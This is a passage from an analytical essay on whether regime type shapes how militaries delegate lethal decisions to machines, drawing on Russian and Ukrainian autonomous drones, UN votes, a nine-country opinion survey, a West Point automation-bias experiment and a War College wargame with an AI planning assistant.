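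Each side has also gone further on a smaller scale. Russia's V2U drone, which appeared in 2025, could search for and select targets by itself, according to Ukrainian military intelligence, quoted in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025). Early examples had a mobile-phone link that let an operator take control, but those Ukraine recovered in October and November 2025 had no link at all.

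CSIS cites an incident in May 2025 as evidence that Russia's V2U drone is autonomous. Seven of the drones left their planned route, circled over a group of vehicles and civilians, and attacked. But V2Us that Ukraine captured in the following two months still had modems, so an operator could have ordered the drones to change course. Later examples of the V2U are stronger evidence of autonomy. Calibre Defence says the V2U's targeting is hard to assess without knowing what its makers trained it to attack.

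Ukraine may have crossed the same line first. A Ukrainian drone engineer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, told *New Scientist* that in 2024 ten drones with no link to a pilot flew at Russian positions near Bakhmut. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Drones sent afterwards to inspect the area showed that the attack had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. His account is the only evidence for the attack. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has also said that Ukraine is testing target-selecting AI in occupied Crimea. Those tests seem to conflict with the ministry's ban on fully autonomous operation, unless the ban exempts experiments.

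Russia's automation may be easier to see than Ukraine's in this war, although secrecy usually makes a closed state's automation harder to see. Ukrainian experts examine Russian wreckage and publish what they find, while Ukraine has good reason to keep its own experiments quiet. Russia's apparent lead in delegating the choice of target may partly reflect this difference in visibility.

### Need, industry, command or regime?

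Battlefield need best explains what the two sides share. Both faced similar jamming, and in their mass-produced drones both automated the final approach first and left the choice of target to a human. Need also explains some of the difference. A short-range FPV pilot can usually see the target before the link fails, while the operator of a long-range drone may lose contact much earlier. Trench Art dates large-scale AI guidance on Ukraine's FPV drones to 2025 and on its longer-range fixed-wing drones to 2026. Those fixed-wing drones are a fairer comparison for the Molniya than FPV drones are. Removing the antenna also has a military advantage, because a drone that sends no signals is harder to detect.

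Industry influenced the form of automation more than its extent. Dubow (2026) argues in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* that Russia trails in advanced AI but has invested in narrow military uses. The Nvidia computer in the Molniya drone costs a few hundred dollars, and resellers supply it despite sanctions. By contrast, Kronshtadt, which depends on state contracts, began promoting plans for coordinated drone swarms in 2021 but has no confirmed swarm in service. By August 2025, observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

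Command style explains the evidence less well. The theory predicted that centralized armies such as Russia's would prefer machines with rules set at headquarters, and the Molniya without an antenna fits this prediction because its operator can't correct it. But Russia's standard drones leave the pilot as much choice as Ukraine's do. A Lancet operator, for example, told an interviewer that he switches on the drone's AI himself in the last phase of an attack. The Molniya, one of Russia's most successful automated weapons, also came from volunteers outside the army's chain of command.

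Fear of disloyal officers explains little here, since drone pilots don't threaten Putin and the software doesn't replace his generals. Regime type may matter more for the risks each side accepts. Russia sent experimental drones that chose their own targets into a city, and CSIS finds that Russia has kept developing such weapons despite civilian casualties. Nobody has reported deaths from Ukraine's tests in Crimea, and its ministry at least has a rule against full autonomy. But Ukraine is fighting mostly on its own territory, where the civilians a drone might mistake for targets are often Ukrainian, so it would have some reason to be careful even under a dictator.

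## Comparisons across many countries and experiments with officers

Russia and Ukraine differ in too many ways for a comparison of their drones to isolate the effect of regime type. Studies of many countries can separate some of the possible causes, and experiments can separate others. But both usually measure things such as purchases, votes or opinions, which are easier to observe than how much authority machines have in use.

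### Who bought armed drones

Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's prone to drone?*, studied what made countries likely to pursue or obtain armed drones between 1994 and 2019. Regime type had no significant effect until 2011, when non-democracies became significantly more likely to do both. Horowitz and colleagues attribute the change to China's entry into the export market, which made drones easier to get, particularly for non-democracies. Security threats such as terrorism also made states more likely to pursue drones, as did seeking international status.

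If autocrats wanted drones because they distrusted their officers, they should have wanted them before 2011 too. Perhaps they did but nobody would sell to them, or perhaps they wanted drones about as much as democracies did and later found a willing supplier. The figures on pursuit can't settle this, because a government has little reason to pursue a weapon it can't get. Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz, in *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?*, count only eighteen countries with armed drones, so a few extra sales could noticeably change the estimates.

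Owning armed drones is a weak sign that a country delegates decisions to machines, because armed drones such as the American Reaper typically had a pilot who decided when to fire. Phalanx and Patriot can fire automatically but don't count as drones, so a country could own no armed drones and still delegate a good deal to software.

Drones are a better measure of a ruler's wish to depend on fewer people. Penn Today's *Penn Researcher Illustrates Impact of Drone Usage in Areas of Conflict* notes that China flew surveillance drones over protests in Xinjiang in 2014, and that armed drones would let dictators go beyond surveillance. But the early domestic uses that Horowitz and colleagues list in *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (2020) are Turkey's strikes on the Kurdistan Workers' Party and Nigeria's on Boko Haram. Both governments hold elections and were fighting armed insurgents, so neither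 case shows a dictator replacing police who might refuse to shoot.

A direct test of delegation would need data on whether each weapon's software can select targets, how often crews let it do so, and who has to approve. Bode and Watts's catalogue of 28 air defence systems covers the first for one kind of weapon. The other two are mostly secret, so even a much larger catalogue would mainly measure what states own.

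### Votes at the United Nations

Every year since 2023, the UN General Assembly or its First Committee, which handles disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons. The Assembly has also voted on a separate resolution about military AI in general. These resolutions express concern and call for more discussion, but none bans a weapon.

| Subject and vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
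| Autonomous weapons, committee, 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| Autonomous weapons, full Assembly, 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| Autonomous weapons, committee, 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| Military AI, committee, 2024 | 165 | 2 | 6 |
| Military AI, full Assembly, 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 |

The 2024 vote on autonomous weapons is the most useful for comparing regimes, because the names of all 18 states that opposed it or abstained are easy to check. The United Nations recorded three votes against, from Belarus, North Korea and Russia, all of them autocracies. The abstainers, listed by the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, are much more mixed:

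- Estonia, Israel, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania are democracies.
- China, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia and Syria were autocracies.
- Fiji, India, Turkey and Ukraine are harder to classify.

Many autocracies also voted in favour, including Algeria and Bahrain, according to the roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). Only autocracies voted against, but a country's regime type would not have helped much to predict whether it abstained. Its location would have helped more, since six of the fifteen abstainers lie on or near Russia's western border. Their governments probably want to keep any weapon that might help against an invasion.

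Governments also change their votes while the regime stays the same. India was one of five states that voted against in 2023, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*, but it abstained a year later. *Large majority against killer robots* (2023) reports that the United States voted in favour in 2023, while China, Israel and Iran abstained.

The American position on military AI in general changed more sharply. According to the United Nations, only North Korea and Russia voted against the resolution in committee in 2024, and the United States did not abstain. In 2025, under a new president, the United States voted against it, as did Israel, Russia, North Korea and Burundi, according to the United Nations. China did not oppose the resolution or abstain in either year.

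Support for the resolutions on autonomous weapons has stayed high. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the 2025 figure, and its *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* apparently refers to the 2026 vote. But a vote for more discussion commits a government to very little, and many of the supporters have no prospect of building such weapons. Russia's delegate, quoted by TechInformed, explained its vote against by arguing that these weapons "can be more effective than a human operator" and can reduce errors.

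Talks that might lead to binding rules are a harder test. These are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified and where any one of them can block a decision. In November 2026 a week of talks in Geneva ended with a promise to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Activists blamed Russia and the United States for weakening the text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations. All seven are democracies, but so is the United States. Military power seems to separate the two sides better than regime type does.

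### What the public accepts in nine countries

If democracy restrains delegation, one would expect voters to object to it. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people online between 28 January and 2 March 2026, with 1,000 in each of nine countries. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely):

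1. analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes
2. recommending safe evacuation routes
3. controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications
4. identifying potential targets for air strikes
5. suggesting attack options during combat
6. running a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

The last use, fully autonomous lethal force, had the lowest average rating in every country. The table compares this rating with the one for finding air strike targets and with agreement, also on a scale from 1 to 7, that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

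| Country | Fully autonomous lethal force | Finding air strike targets | Machines should never decide alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3.89 | 4.67 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 4.15 | 4.92 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 4.22 | 4.93 | 6.12 |
| United States | 4.31 | 4.85 | 6.05 |
| France | 4.42 | 5.03 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 4.65 | 5.04 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 4.87 | 5.22 | 6.09 |
| China | 4.98 | 5.41 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.06 | 5.38 | 5.71 |

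Only the British average for autonomous lethal force falls below 4, the midpoint of the scale. Yet the same publics strongly agreed that machines should never make such decisions alone. Many people evidently hold this principle but would make an exception for a system that defends against enemy units on a battlefield. They might be less willing to make one for a system that attacks a city.

China is the only autocracy in the survey, so its results can't separate the effect of regime type from everything else particular to China. Even so, they don't suggest that regime type has a large effect. Taiwan, a democracy that fears a Chinese invasion, accepts autonomous lethal force about as readily as China does. The gap between them is 0.08 points, which could easily be chance, compared with 1.17 points between Taiwan and Britain, the most and least accepting democracies. Across all six uses, only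 about 5 per cent of the variation in support is between countries, and the rest is between people in the same country.

Respondents' general views of AI best predicted their support for its military uses. Each extra point on a scale of AI's perceived benefits to society was associated with 0.45 points more support. Hawkish views about military force came second, at 0.17 points. Chinese respondents averaged 5.24 on the benefits scale and British respondents 4.37. That difference would account for roughly 0.39 points of support, while the gap in support between the two countries, averaged over the six uses, was 0.78. About half of the gap may therefore reflect greater Chinese enthusiasm for AI in general.

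People who believed AI is dangerous also supported military AI slightly more. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people who fear the technology think their country needs it because rivals will have it. The survey can't confirm this explanation, but if it is right, warnings about military AI could increase voters' support for buying it.

### What answers from China can show

Chinese respondents have reason to be careful when asked about "the military", because the army belongs to the ruling party and online survey companies know who their panel members are. Some of their answers look suspiciously loyal. They rated their trust in China to behave responsibly in the world at 6.17 out of 7, while Americans rated the United States at 4.64. The Chinese respondents may be sincere, but it is impossible to tell from the rating alone.

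The survey let people reply that they could not assess a use of AI. Only 6.6 per cent of Chinese respondents gave this reply for all six ratings, compared with 28.5 per cent in France. The low Chinese figure does not prove that respondents felt free to answer, because a nervous person may find a favourable rating safer than no rating. But the figure in Taiwan was almost as low, at 7.2 per cent, and people there have no such reason for caution.

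Chinese respondents rated the first five uses between 5.40 and 5.52 and autonomous lethal force clearly lower, so they did not simply approve of everything. The lower rating could reflect their sincere judgment or caution about contradicting the official position, since the PLA's own newspaper regularly assures its readers that human commanders make the final decision.

Another weakness of the comparison is that people in different countries may use a seven-point scale differently. Jungherr and colleagues tested for this and advise treating the national averages as approximate. The sample also leaves out Chinese people who don't use the internet. The safest conclusion from the Chinese data is that internet users there distinguish between autonomous lethal force and other military AI, in the same direction as people elsewhere. How much they support either is less certain.

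Researchers could reduce the problem with a list experiment. Half the respondents would see five uses of AI, the other half would see the same five plus an autonomous weapon, and everyone would report only how many they accept. The difference between the two averages estimates the share of respondents who accept the weapon, without revealing any one person's opinion.

None of this measures what Chinese officers think, or whether the party would care if the public objected. In democracies too, the survey records opinions but not their effect on governments.

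### Cadets, civilians and a computer's advice

Surveys measure what people say they would accept, while experiments can test what they do with a machine's advice. People may show automation bias or its opposite, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is right. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) cite the *Vincennes* as an example of aversion. They write that Aegis correctly identified the airliner as civilian and that the crew rejected this identification. Their description of Aegis conflicts with Bode and Watts's account of what the system could do.

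In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took part in an aircraft identification experiment. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022. The civilians came from a nine-country survey whose respondents included urban residents of China and Russia.

Each participant saw ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. In most rounds, participants then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst. The instructions described the adviser as extensively tested or as still in testing, and the advice was right or wrong at random. Participants could keep their answer or switch. The main comparison uses the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against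 the picture.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice (automation bias) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice (algorithm aversion) | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The last two rows are shares of all the decisions analysed, whether the advice was right or wrong. When the AI was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3 per cent chance of following it and civilians an 18.2 per cent chance, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, and whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference. Neither distinction had a significant effect among civilians. The cadets therefore seem to have paid attention to how reliable the advice was.

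The reason is less clear. The task had two possible answers, so the civilians' practice score of 52 per cent was barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The model adjusts for practice scores, but a few practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The cadets also did the task three years after the civilians, when chatbots had made AI familiar. They were all at an American academy, while the civilians came from several countries. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training probably helped but acknowledge that they can't prove it.

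The aversion figures need even more caution, because they are poor evidence that cadets distrust machines. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44 per cent of rounds, which would give about 519 decisions with advice. The study analyses 516, so it appears to include cadets who had already given the right answer before the AI agreed with them and so had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues also caution that their measure can't distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

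### Staff officers in a wargame

Planning a campaign has little in common with identifying an aircraft in ten seconds. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which officers used Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran the language model GPT-4o.

On 18 July, one team in a game about the Pacific had access to Donovan. The organisers had discouraged its use at the start because of problems in earlier experiments, but the team turned to it as soon as the rules allowed. Donovan produced a plan that looked sound but ignored resource limits. The officers noticed the flaw about thirty minutes into play, but one still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team changed course so late that it nearly lost the game.

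In the other exercise, on 1 July, Army strategists had to recommend an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. They chose a much less aggressive policy than Donovan had first proposed, so these officers did not simply defer to Donovan. But neither they nor Donovan considered Taiwan, which the instructor thought an important omission.

Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models can't reason about situations without precedent, because they work from patterns in their training data. The Taiwan episode only weakly supports such a general claim. The scenario did not mention Taiwan, the students overlooked it too, and much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o. It is better evidence that a model won't necessarily make up for what its users forget. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and they report no measured comparison with a team working without AI for either game.

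The Pacific game still adds to the West Point results because its advice was harder to check. A cadet could check the AI's advice against three features of a picture, but an officer checking a campaign plan has to work through supplies, distances and timetables, which is much of the work the software was supposed to save. Officers who are good at rejecting an obviously wrong answer may accept a flawed plan that looks plausible. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that staffs think about a problem before consulting the software, and that training include cases in which it fails.

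### The missing test in autocracies

Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. If they are right, nobody had published a comparable test of officers from China, Russia or other autocracies by May 2026. The civilian sample included Chinese and Russian participants, but the study reports no separate results for them.

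Even repeating the West Point experiment exactly at a Chinese academy might miss the most important effect, because cadets in that experiment lost nothing if they wrongly overruled the AI. An officer who fears a purge has more to lose and may follow software he doesn't believe. Psychologically, this isn't automation bias, but it gives the software the same influence.

Researchers could test this part of the argument without access to the PLA. They could repeat the aircraft task with American or European officers and tell half of them that a superior would review every decision to reject the AI's advice. If those officers followed more wrong advice than the others, the result would suggest that close supervision can increase a machine's influence even when nobody has decided to delegate to it. Running the same test in armies with different command styles would show whether officers used to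 mission command resist that pressure better.
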